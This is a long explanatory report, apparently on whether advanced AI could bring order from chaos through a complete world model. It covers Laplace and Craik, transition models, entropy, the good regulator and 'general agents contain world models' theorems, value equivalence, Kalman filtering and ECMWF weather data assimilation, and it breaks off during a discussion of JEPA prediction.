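# Can advanced AI create order from chaos by seeing reality as a whole? What a complete world model would require

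## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. One popular account holds that such a system would be powerful because it would see the world as a whole, clearly and without bias, while people see only a small part of it, coloured by habit and self-interest. On this account, the system would understand what causes what, so it would act well and could bring order to systems that people find hopelessly disordered. The closest technical idea is the *world model*, roughly a stand-in for reality that a system can use to try out actions before taking them. Fortune (2026) reports that two prominent researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, have each raised about $1 billion for companies that develop world models.

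The claim bundles five assertions, and anyone who wants to test it has to take them one at a time:

1. The system sees the whole: no fact that bears on what happens next escapes it.
2. It sees without bias: nothing in its observations, data or training moves its conclusions away from the truth.
3. It therefore knows causes, and can tell what would happen if someone stepped in and changed something.
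4. It can therefore predict what looks chaotic, and put it in order.
5. It therefore acts well.

Each "therefore" needs its own evidence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a case in which researchers trained a neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy because malignant lesions in the training photographs more often had one beside them. The photographs were accurate and the association was real, but the ruler had nothing to do with what makes a lesion malignant. The last step can also fail, because much the same knowledge of pharmacology can be used to treat people or to poison them.

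### Laplace's intelligence and Craik's small-scale model

In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* of 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the oldest full statement of the ideal that people still regularly cite. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyze all this information. It could describe the motion of everything from the largest bodies to the lightest atom in a single formula. To it, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past.

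Laplace's ideal requires complete data about one moment, complete laws, and unlimited calculation. He thought that astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence, but that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it. The intelligence he described only calculates. It has no goals and no means of acting, so even if it could exist, it would settle the questions about seeing and predicting but leave open whether it would act well.

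In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed a more modest kind of model. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his suggestion that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and so react more fully, safely and competently. Such a model lets a person predict what would happen if they stepped in front of a train without having to do it. It is useful because it leaves out almost everything except what the choice at hand depends on, so although it is an ancestor of today's world models, it is not a scaled-down attempt at Laplace's intelligence.

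AI researchers took up the idea early. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a hand-built model to answer questions about a table-top world of blocks, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Hand-built models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Researchers later revived the idea with neural networks that learn their models from data.

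### State, action and transition probability

A heated room is enough to fix the vocabulary. Suppose that the room has three possible temperatures: cold, right and hot. A thermostat reads the temperature every ten minutes and has two *actions* to choose from, heater on or heater off. The *state* is the full set of facts at one moment on which what happens next depends, and here, to begin with, it is just the temperature. A *transition probability*, written P(s'|s,a), is the chance that state s' follows when someone takes action a in state s. With invented but plausible numbers, the room looks like this:

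| Now | Heater | Next: cold | Next: right | Next: hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | on | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | on | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hot | on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold | off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | off | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hot | off | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Those eighteen numbers are a *world model*, meaning that one can use them to compute how the world is likely to change, given its present state and an action. Suppose a room is cold and the heater stays on for two steps. The room can end up right by staying cold and then warming (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), or by warming at once and then staying as it is (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24). That makes a 40% chance of "right", with 56% for "hot" and 4% for "cold". Switching the heater on for one step and then off gives a 32% chance of "right" and 68% of "cold". With the model, one can compare the two plans without running either. The model cannot settle which plan is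 better, because nothing in the table ranks a hot room above or below a cold one. Somebody has to supply that ranking, which the general scheme in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes separately, as a reward function for the task.

An ordinary thermostat contains no such table. It follows the rule "if cold, switch on". Engineers call this kind of rule a policy, which maps what a device has observed to what it does. The rule is enough to keep the room tolerable, which slightly supports Brooks's view.

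If someone can open a window, the state has to include the window as well as the temperature, because the heater will warm two equally cold rooms at different rates when only one has its window open. A thermostat with no sensor for the window has *partial observability*: its observations do not reveal the whole state. Anything that acts in the world is normally in this condition. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Li's company, defines the state of the world as a complete description of every object, position, velocity and property, and adds that no agent inside the world ever sees it directly. Laplace's intelligence is the exception by definition. It observes everything, and every entry in its table is 0 or 1.

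A *complete* world model would predict everything that will happen, and everything that would happen under any action, at every level of detail. The eighteen numbers fall far short of that even for one room, because they cannot be used to predict the draught by the door, the electricity bill or the day the heater breaks. Most builders of world models do not aim for completeness. Zhu writes that a model need not reproduce every detail of reality but should capture the properties relevant to its purpose; a model of the atmosphere, for example, captures those that matter for forecasting.

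### Three things called world models

Many products and papers use the term "world model" to mean something else. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition. It noted that people use the label both for systems that predict the result of an action and for video generators that don't represent actions. Most uses fall into three groups.

By "world model", some people mean a representation of the present state. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the term this way in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. He says that anyone watching a film builds a model of the people in it, their motives and what has happened so far, and keeps updating it. In the room example, the model would include the facts that the room is cold and the window is open.

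Others mean a predictor of change, and this report uses that definition. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), another survey, defines it as a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The table for the room is a mapping of this kind.

The third use is for a generator of explorable scenes. Google's Project Genie turns a short text or a picture into a place that a user can explore on screen. According to Mint, a scene lasts at most 60 seconds before it starts to degrade, and in a generated shop the next aisle does not exist until the user walks into it. A realistic video of the shop also would not reveal that a broken freezer at the back is making the fish rot, which may be the most important fact for anyone deciding what to do about the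 shop.

World Labs calls such scene generators *renderers* and judges them by how good they look. Its other two categories are *simulators*, which output the state itself with sound geometry and physics, and *planners*, which output actions. A planner may or may not use a world model, but it is not itself one under the definition adopted here. Mistaking a renderer for a simulator can be dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) describes a self-driving car trained and tested in the same simulated city. If the simulated roads are less slippery in rain than real ones, the car learns to drive too fast in the wet and still passes its test.

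Predictors also differ from one another. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, that uses the solar system as its example. At the bottom is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. Above it is an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, which shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. The step from orrery to simulator matters for the claim about causes, because an orrery predicts well only as long as nobody interferes with the system it models.

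One system could in principle do all three jobs. *WorldFoundry* (2026) defines a generative world model as a learned system that maintains a lasting state, changes it in response to outside interventions, corrects it with new observations and generates what an observer would see. This definition is ambitious as a description of existing products. *From Generation to Simulation* argues that today's generators still fall well short of a rigorous simulator.

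### Two meanings of chaos, and a measure of order

The phrase "order from chaos" combines two largely unrelated ideas. In mathematics, *deterministic chaos* is behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even though the rules involve no chance. A very simple rule can produce it, such as repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole-number part. If one run starts at 0.2000 and another at 0.2001, the gap between them grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, from 0.0001 to 0.1024. The weather behaves similarly, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast it.

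In everyday use, "chaos" means disorder, such as a ransacked office or a warehouse where nobody knows what is on which shelf. A shuffled pack of cards lying on a table is disordered in this sense but not deterministically chaotic, since it will be in the same order tomorrow. A double pendulum (one rod hanging from the end of another) is the opposite case, an orderly machine with two moving parts whose swings soon become unpredictable. An AI's ability to sort the cards would therefore be no evidence that it could predict the pendulum.

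*Entropy* measures disorder, in bits, by how widely probability is spread over possible states. It is the sum of each state's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed: H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has two equally likely states and an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has six, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. A well-shuffled 52-card pack has about 226 bits.

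A person can bring the 226 bits down to zero in two ways. One is to gain knowledge by turning the cards over and reading them, which makes the person certain of the order but leaves every card where it was. The other is to create order by sorting the pack, which puts it in the same arrangement whatever order it was in before. The claim about AGI shifts from gaining knowledge to creating order, and this is easy to miss because the same formula measures both.

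Low entropy can be undesirable. If the heater stays on permanently, the room in the table is certain to end up hot. Its entropy is then zero bits, but it is too hot for anyone to want to sit in. In this report, *order* therefore means low entropy over the states that someone cares about, and whether it is the right order depends on what they want.

### Who stands where

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now researches world models at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that AMI intends to develop a "universal world model" as the basis for a generally intelligent system. This differs from Laplace's idea because, according to AMI Labs, its models learn abstract representations of sensor data while "ignoring unpredictable details". LeCun and Manyika (2026)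 give an example from fluid dynamics, where an engineer sometimes needs only the lift and drag and can predict them at a coarse scale without simulating the flow in detail. "Universal" here seems to mean that the method should work for both a factory and a hospital, not that it would capture every fact about either.

Elon Musk's company xAI aims to seek truth. Musk wants an AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe, and he argues that such a system would also be safe. He is the most prominent person to infer directly that an AI that sees the world accurately will act well.

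Mitchell first doubts the term "world model" itself, which she calls a buzzword without an agreed definition. In the sequel to her essay, *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (2025), she proposes asking which questions a given model should be able to answer, and how easily. This test is workable because it replaces the question of whether a system has a world model, which invites a dispute over definitions, with specific questions whose answers can be graded.

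Others think a separate effort to build world models is unnecessary. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training a large language model already amounts to "learning a world model", because a system could hardly compress so much text without learning the principles behind it. Li disagrees and calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". The newsletter essay *World models and AI* predicts that joining accurate world models to language models will prove impossible, because science has worked on such models for centuries with limited success and connecting them to language is just as hard. These difficulties are a reason to expect slow progress, but they are far from proof that the project is impossible.

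## Deciding how much of the world the model must contain

Rodney Brooks thought that engineers could achieve a great deal with rules like the thermostat's, which need no table of probabilities. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, he argued that a machine needs no internal copy of the world because it can always look at the world again. He thought all intelligent behaviour could emerge from this loop of sensing and acting. If he was right, a complete world model is unnecessary, and the claim that an AGI must see the whole is wrong.

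In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that later work has largely supported him. Some "model-free" agents, which learn a policy directly and have no separate component for predicting the world, can handle a wide range of tasks. But there is growing evidence that such agents learn a model anyway. The open question is therefore whether a capable agent can avoid having a world model, more than whether engineers have to build one.

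### The good regulator theorem

An older result seems to contradict Brooks outright. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and used "regulator" to mean anything that responds to events in a system so as to steer the outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter's brain must respond to variations in a pheasant's angle, the wind and the light so that the shot still hits. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible.

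Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. Suppose that a regulator is already as good as possible, but that it sometimes responds to the same event in different ways, which lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the more likely outcome would always lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been as good as possible. Any responses it mixes for one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one and drop the rest. This leaves a fixed mapping from events to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

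The proof does not require the regulator's responses to differ from one event to the next. A heater that is always on reduces the room's entropy to zero, the lowest possible value, and "always on" is a valid mapping from temperatures to settings. A heater with its switch jammed on therefore counts as a model of the room under this definition. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they thought these regulators needlessly complex.

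John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the original good regulator paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a piece of mathematics, because "making a model" usually means reconstructing a system's variables. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem can't count as evidence that an agent needs one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that whenever an agent regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret it as having something like a model. This saves part of the idea, but it moves the model from the agent to the observer. The result may well be true of a thermostat, but it does little to help a builder decide what to put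 inside one.

Wentworth also offers a repair, which is to require that the regulator's information pass through a bottleneck. Under that condition, any regulator that is both optimal and minimal has to build a real model inside itself. Imagine someone who may look round a house once and keep only short notes, and who learns afterwards whether the job is to heat the house, sell it or get a piano up its stairs. They can't write down the right action, because they don't yet know the job, and they have no room to write down everything they saw. The best notes are a compact description of the house. A description is more useful here than a fixed response because the possible jobs are so varied.

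### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good at many goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its world. They make no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

A goal in their setting is a sequence of steps, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next moment or eventually. The number of steps is the *goal depth*, n. If a goal offers alternative sequences, its depth is the length of the longest one. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *failure rate*, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed with probability 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.81.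 The theorem covers agents that stay within some δ on every goal up to depth n.

The method for extracting the model is a series of either-or questions. Suppose someone wants to recover the chance that a cold room warms to the right temperature when the heater is on, which is 0.8 in the previous section's table. They have the agent make the room cold and switch the heater on ten times, and they let it choose between two bets on the result. The agent takes the low bet by first switching the heater on, and it wins if the room warms on at most k of the ten tries. It takes the high bet by first switching the heater off, and it wins if the room warms on more than k. That first action serves only to show which bet the agent thinks is better.

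The questioner then raises k one step at a time. At k = 7 the high bet wins 68% of the time, so a flawless agent takes it. At k = 8 it wins only 38% of the time, so the agent switches to the low bet. Dividing 8 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.8. This is exactly right only by coincidence, because ten tries can only give an answer in tenths. More tries give a finer scale. By asking about every combination of state, action and result, the questioner can fill in the whole table without examining the agent's internals.

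For agents that are not flawless, the switch may come too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability. Each try takes two steps of the goal and the signal takes one more, so N tries make a depth of 2N + 1.

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or manages longer goals, and longer goals can make up for much lower reliability. Raising δ from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the error bound by only about 3.2, so an agent that achieves very long goals a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have an accurate model. The proof requires competence only at the either-or questions, which are a small subset of all goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without a model.

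Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the next moment. If the goal is for a cold room to be at the right temperature in ten minutes, the agent only has to know that switching the heating on gives a better chance than switching it off, whether that chance is 0.8 or 0.3. Brooks's view still holds for reflexes and for any device that, like the thermostat, can do its job one step at a time.

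Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and questioned them with a simplified version of the either-or goals. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Going deeper than about 100 made hardly any difference, probably because the questions had already extracted nearly everything the agents had learned. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average.

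But these agents worked by learning an explicit model and planning with it. The experiment is good evidence that the questions can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It is no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model will end up with one, so that conclusion depends entirely on the theorem.

### Rare transitions

The error bound also leaves open how much the model could omit, especially about rare events. For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and goals of depth 51, which allow 25 tries per question, the error is at most √(2 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.10 for a transition with P = 0.5, and at most √(2 × 0.0099 / 50), or about 0.02, for one with P = 0.01. The second limit is smaller, but it is twice the probability itself, so the bound doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible.

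An event with a 1% chance of happening on each try has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 tries, so the agent already takes the low bet at k = 0. It would make the same choice if the event were impossible or had a 2% chance, so the questioner can't tell these three cases apart.

An event that is rare in one step can be common over a day. If the heater had a 1% chance of blowing a fuse in each ten-minute step, running it all day would blow about 1.4 fuses on average.

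To bring the guaranteed error for P = 0.01 down to 0.001, a tenth of the probability, n − 1 has to reach 2 × 0.0099 / 0.000001 = 19,800, so the agent must be competent at goals with about 19,800 steps in sequence. The formula overstates the depth a flawless agent needs, because it also covers agents that make mistakes. A flawless agent switches bets within one success of the expected number, so 1,000 tries would be enough, or a depth of about 2,000. Either way, the required depth is many times greater than for common events.

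Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. Such a model is sensible for most purposes. But someone running a chemical plant may want a model mainly for the rare transitions, and an agent's general competence at ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that it has learned them.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

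The 2025 theorem covers only agents that observe the whole state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some conditions.

If agents may randomise, δ must be below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the low bet and the high bet wins half the time whatever the odds. The best possible agent wins at most twice as often, so the coin-tosser achieves a failure rate of 1/2 while knowing nothing. An agent with a lower failure rate must favour the better bet whenever the odds are lopsided enough, so the questioner can look for the value of k at which its preference changes. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker. With δ = 0.1, 25 tries and P = 0.5, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.19, compared with about 0.11 from the original formula.

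Cifuentes proves that the extension to partial observability holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, so it can never tell where it is. This works because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required tries, and it can achieve a goal without noticing. Only its first decision, picking a bet, requires knowledge.

The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the true probabilities. For example, a thermostat with no sensor for the window would need to know how windows behave to do well at goals about the window, but it might not need to know this for goals about its own readings. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, as it usually does in practice.

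Cifuentes makes the premise of the original theorem easier to satisfy by showing that goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as "two successes in a row or five failures in a row". By contrast, "at most seven successes out of ten" stands for a long list of alternative sequences, one for each order in which successes and failures could come. With these simpler two-alternative goals, the error for agents that do not randomise falls in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

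### What the theorems assume and leave open

Both theorems assume an idealised world with a finite number of states and actions, transition probabilities that never change, and an agent that can get from any state to any other. The heated room meets these conditions, but a hospital does not, because a patient who dies cannot return to an earlier state and the bacteria in the wards evolve resistance to the drugs.

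An agent also does not necessarily use the model that others can recover from its choices. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains the information, and they leave open whether the agent plans with it and in what sense the agent knows it. When two things change at the same moment, the recovered probabilities also do not determine which causes the other. A related 2024 theorem on causal models addresses this gap.

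The completeness of the world model comes from the theorems' assumptions about states and goals. The theorems take the list of states as given, so an agent that is good at every goal about temperature must have a good model of temperature but may have no model of the electricity bill. The goals also include many that nobody would set, such as warming a room on at most seven occasions out of ten. The conclusion that an agent must know everything rests on the very strong premise that it must be good at everything.

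Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents satisfy it. They consider agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is anything short of optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal on which it does worse. They therefore propose testing agents one transition at a time. Success on a shopping website, for instance, may hinge on logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order form, while the agent can be quite wrong about the rest of the site without any harm. For a single transition on which the agent performs well enough, with δ below 1/2, they prove this bound:

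|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

A flawless agent has only the first term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For any other agent, the second term remains and does not shrink as the goals get deeper. The certification procedure also needs the true transition probability as an input, so a tester can use it only on parts of the world where that probability is already known.

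### Being right only where it matters

In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalized the idea that a model may be wrong wherever its errors make no difference, calling it the *value equivalence principle*. The definition uses a set of policies that the agent might follow and a set of value functions, each of which gives every state a number for how good it is to be there. Two models are value equivalent if, for every policy and value function in those sets, they give the same expected sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. As long as the agent's planning stays within the sets, an inaccurate model that is value equivalent to the real world works as well as an accurate one.

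Suppose the owner of the heated room scores "right" as 1 and both "cold" and "hot" as 0. Switching on the heater in a cold room makes it right with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it cold, so the expected score after one step is 0.8. A false model that assigns the remaining 0.2 to "hot" gives the same expected score, although it is wrong about what happens when the heater fails to make the room right. If the owner then buys a piano that heat would damage and changes the score for "hot" to −1, the true table still gives 0.8, but the false model gives 0.6.

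This example also shows how value equivalence fits with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Adding policies and value functions rules out more false models, and once the sets contain every policy and value function, only the true transition probabilities remain. An agent with a few fixed goals can manage with a crude model, but as the range of goals widens, the model must become more accurate about every state those goals involve.

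A builder should therefore start by listing the goals the system must serve, then work out which states and transitions the model has to get right. Zhu adds that a system can use several models to represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail. The risk is that the list will leave out a goal. If a model is accurate only where the listed goals need it to be, its errors elsewhere will go unnoticed until a new goal depends on those parts.

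### The objection that complex systems defeat modelling

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no useful shortcut of this kind can lead to AGI. They say that the human brain is a complex system and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would need a mathematical model good enough to predict the brain's behaviour. They hold that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system, so AGI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) sets out their argument and replies to it.

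Landgrebe and Smith give several reasons for the crucial step about prediction. A complex system's behaviour depends on more than the one or two moments just before, and averaging over time and space loses information that matters. There is therefore no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training data. In their view, approximations will not help either, because the results drift away from reality exponentially. The argument applies to the agent's surroundings as well as to its brain, since an AGI would have to act among people, languages and economies, which are also complex systems. They conclude that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that is to take over complex tasks from people. A self-driving car, for example, would need reliability that only mathematical proof can give.

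Rapaport rejects that standard. People are not perfect drivers, and nobody asks them to prove they are safe. He would judge self-driving cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some are of new kinds. More generally, people act in a complex world with incomplete knowledge, and an AGI would only have to come within the range of human ability, which would not require copying a brain.

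He also finds a gap in Landgrebe and Smith's argument for impossibility. They claim that no mathematics could ever model a complex system, not just that no known mathematics can, but their evidence is mostly a survey of current methods that fall short, along with the opinions of eminent physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg. They offer no proof comparable to the one that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. One of the books on complex systems that they cite even rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible.

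Rapaport goes further and argues that a perfect model might be a handicap. He draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who pointed out in 1985 that every model has to ignore most of its subject, and that a thinker who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. On this view, partial models make intelligent action possible for both machines and people.

Rapaport is more convincing than Landgrebe and Smith about AGI. But their case is much stronger against a *complete* world model, which would need exact answers at every level of detail. Part of their worry also holds in a more precise form. Richens and colleagues point out that where an agent cannot feasibly learn how its surroundings work, nothing guarantees that it will succeed at long sequences of steps, however well it does elsewhere. Human competence shows that partial models can be good enough for a great deal, but not which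 details a builder can safely omit. The only way to find out is to test the model on the tasks it must support.

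## Learning a model from partial observations, and testing it

Most of the states that matter can't be observed directly. Zhu describes this with two sets of probabilities. P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the world moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, and P(o|s) is the probability that the agent observes o when the world is in state s. The agent has only its observations and a record of its own actions. From these it can work out a *belief state*, which is a probability for every state the world might be in.

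The thermostat with no sensor for the window could do this. Suppose the window is open 10% of the time and nobody touches it for the next half-hour. The heater warms a cold room in one step with probability 0.8 if the window is closed, as before, and 0.3 if it is open. It therefore fails to warm the room 20% of the time with the window closed and 70% of the time with it open. After one failure, the probability that the window is open rises to 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 28%. A second failure raises it to 58% and a third to 83%.

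To get that far, the thermostat needs a model of how open windows affect rooms and a memory of its earlier readings. Without that memory, it would start again from 10% with each reading and never get past 28%.

### Combining a forecast with a reading

For continuous quantities, such as temperature, the standard version of this calculation is the *Kalman filter*. It alternates between a prediction step, which uses the transition model to carry the last estimate forward in time, and an update step, which corrects that prediction with a new observation.

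Suppose the model forecasts 20°C with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 2, and a thermometer reads 23°C with a standard deviation of 1. The filter squares both to get variances, 4 and 1, and works out how far to move from the forecast towards the reading:

gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, so the new standard deviation is about 0.9

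The estimate is closer to the thermometer reading than to the forecast because the thermometer is more reliable. Combining the two gives a more certain estimate than either source alone, even when the forecast is poor.

The calculation depends on accurate error estimates. If the filter's forecast error is wrongly set at 0.5, the gain falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 20.6. The filter also reports a standard deviation of about 0.45, so its estimate is further from the reading while its reported uncertainty is smaller. A filter that keeps underestimating its forecast error can discount good evidence indefinitely.

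The filter can also correct estimates of things that nobody measured. Suppose the 20°C forecast was for two rooms, a kitchen with a thermometer and a bedroom without one, and that past forecast errors in the two rooms have a correlation of 0.5. The kitchen reading of 23°C also moves the bedroom estimate, from 20 to 21.2, and reduces its standard deviation from 2 to about 1.8. The bedroom gets a smaller correction than the kitchen because the errors in the two rooms are only partly correlated. With enough known correlations, a few scattered instruments can inform estimates for every part of a system.

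### From scattered observations to one atmosphere

Weather centres do this for the whole planet and call it *data assimilation*. As Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues explain in *From space to forecast*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million quality-controlled ones available to its forecasting system. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments. These instruments measure radiation, and the centre has to infer the state of the air from it, including temperature and humidity.

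The product is a description of the atmosphere on a regular grid. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on forecasting directly from observations, reports that the grid has points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels, and that each 12-hour cycle uses over 20 million observations. Dividing the Earth's surface into 9 km squares gives about 6.3 million columns of air, or some 860 million boxes across the 137 levels. *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*, ECMWF's own history, puts the number of values to be set at around a billion, which is roughly fifty for every observation.

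Twenty million observations cannot determine a billion unknowns on their own. The rest of the information comes from the previous forecast and from physics. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation or 4D-Var, looks for the starting state with the smallest total penalty. One part of the penalty grows as the state departs from the previous forecast, and the other grows as it departs from the observations. For the single temperature above, the penalty would be

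J(x) = (x − 20)² / 2² + (x − 23)² / 1²

which is smallest at x = 22.4, the same answer as the filter's. For the atmosphere, the method runs the weather model forward from each candidate state and compares the result with every observation at the time and place where an instrument made it. A satellite reading in the afternoon can therefore correct the estimated wind that morning, as long as the physics connects the two.

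To estimate how uncertain each day's forecast is, ECMWF runs several assimilations side by side, each with slightly altered observations and model states, and measures the spread between them. Where the spread is wide, it gives the observations more weight. In a test on a tropical cyclone near the Philippines in May 2011, this helped to place the storm more accurately. The centre used to treat its weather model as perfect during each assimilation, and steady temperature errors built up in the stratosphere until it allowed for faults in the model. The assimilation problem is so large that the centre still has to use methods that assume bell-shaped errors and only mild nonlinearity.

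This estimate is probably the closest anyone has come to seeing a large part of the world as a whole, and most of it is inferred. Dance (2025) notes that observations alone can't describe the weather everywhere. The estimate covers the whole globe, but anything much smaller than 9 km, such as the wind in a particular street, appears only as part of an average.

Weather forecasting also gives a rough idea of how much an observer gains from better observations. ECMWF tracks how many days ahead its forecasts of upper-air pressure patterns stay above a fixed level of accuracy. That rose from 5 days in 2002 to 6.3 days in 2022. When the centre ran one unchanging system over the same two decades, so that only the observations improved, the gain was 0.4 days. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the progress came from better models and better use of observations, and one-third from better observations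 themselves.

Machine learning has started to take over parts of the process. AI weather models also start from an assimilated state, and they learn from decades of past assimilated states. But Meteorological Technology International reports that an ECMWF system, AIFS-DOP, learns directly from observations and reconstructs a full atmospheric state from sparse data. It produced estimates at six-hour intervals for 1981 to 2022 in one working day, though at a resolution of about 112 km.

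### What a learned model predicts, and what it leaves out

Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, but nobody has a full set for a kitchen or a warehouse. A system there has to use the same partial observations both to estimate the state and to learn how it changes. The main designs differ in what they predict, which matters because training penalises a model only for errors in its predictions. The model can therefore discard any information that doesn't affect them.

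The most direct approach is to predict the next observation, which for a camera is the next frame of video. Zhu gives the usual training loss as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the frame that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Simpler versions output one predicted frame, and their loss is its squared difference from the real one. These have trouble when several outcomes are possible. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the single frame with the lowest average loss shows a faint smear in both places.

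The internet holds an enormous amount of video, but the video rarely comes with a record of the actions taken in it. A model trained on it averages over the behaviour in the footage. After enough dashboard video, it will predict that a car approaching a red light slows down, which is useless for planning what to do if the car doesn't brake. Google's Genie addresses this by learning a set of action codes from unlabelled video and using them to steer its predictions, which lets users control the scene. Zhu notes that linking such codes to commands a real machine can execute is still a challenge.

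A model that predicts frames has to reproduce nearly all visible detail, down to individual leaves, but it doesn't have to keep track of what is off screen. Each predicted frame also becomes the input for the next. This may help explain why Project Genie limits scenes to 60 seconds. At 24 frames a second, a minute contains 1,440 predictions. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that spoiled the scene, about 24% of scenes would last the full minute without one.

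**Predicting a summary of the picture.** LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, z, and a predictor predicts the next list from the current one (and from the action, in versions that use actions). A typical loss is the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one, ‖ẑ − z‖². The model never has to redraw the picture, so z can leave out details such as the leaves.

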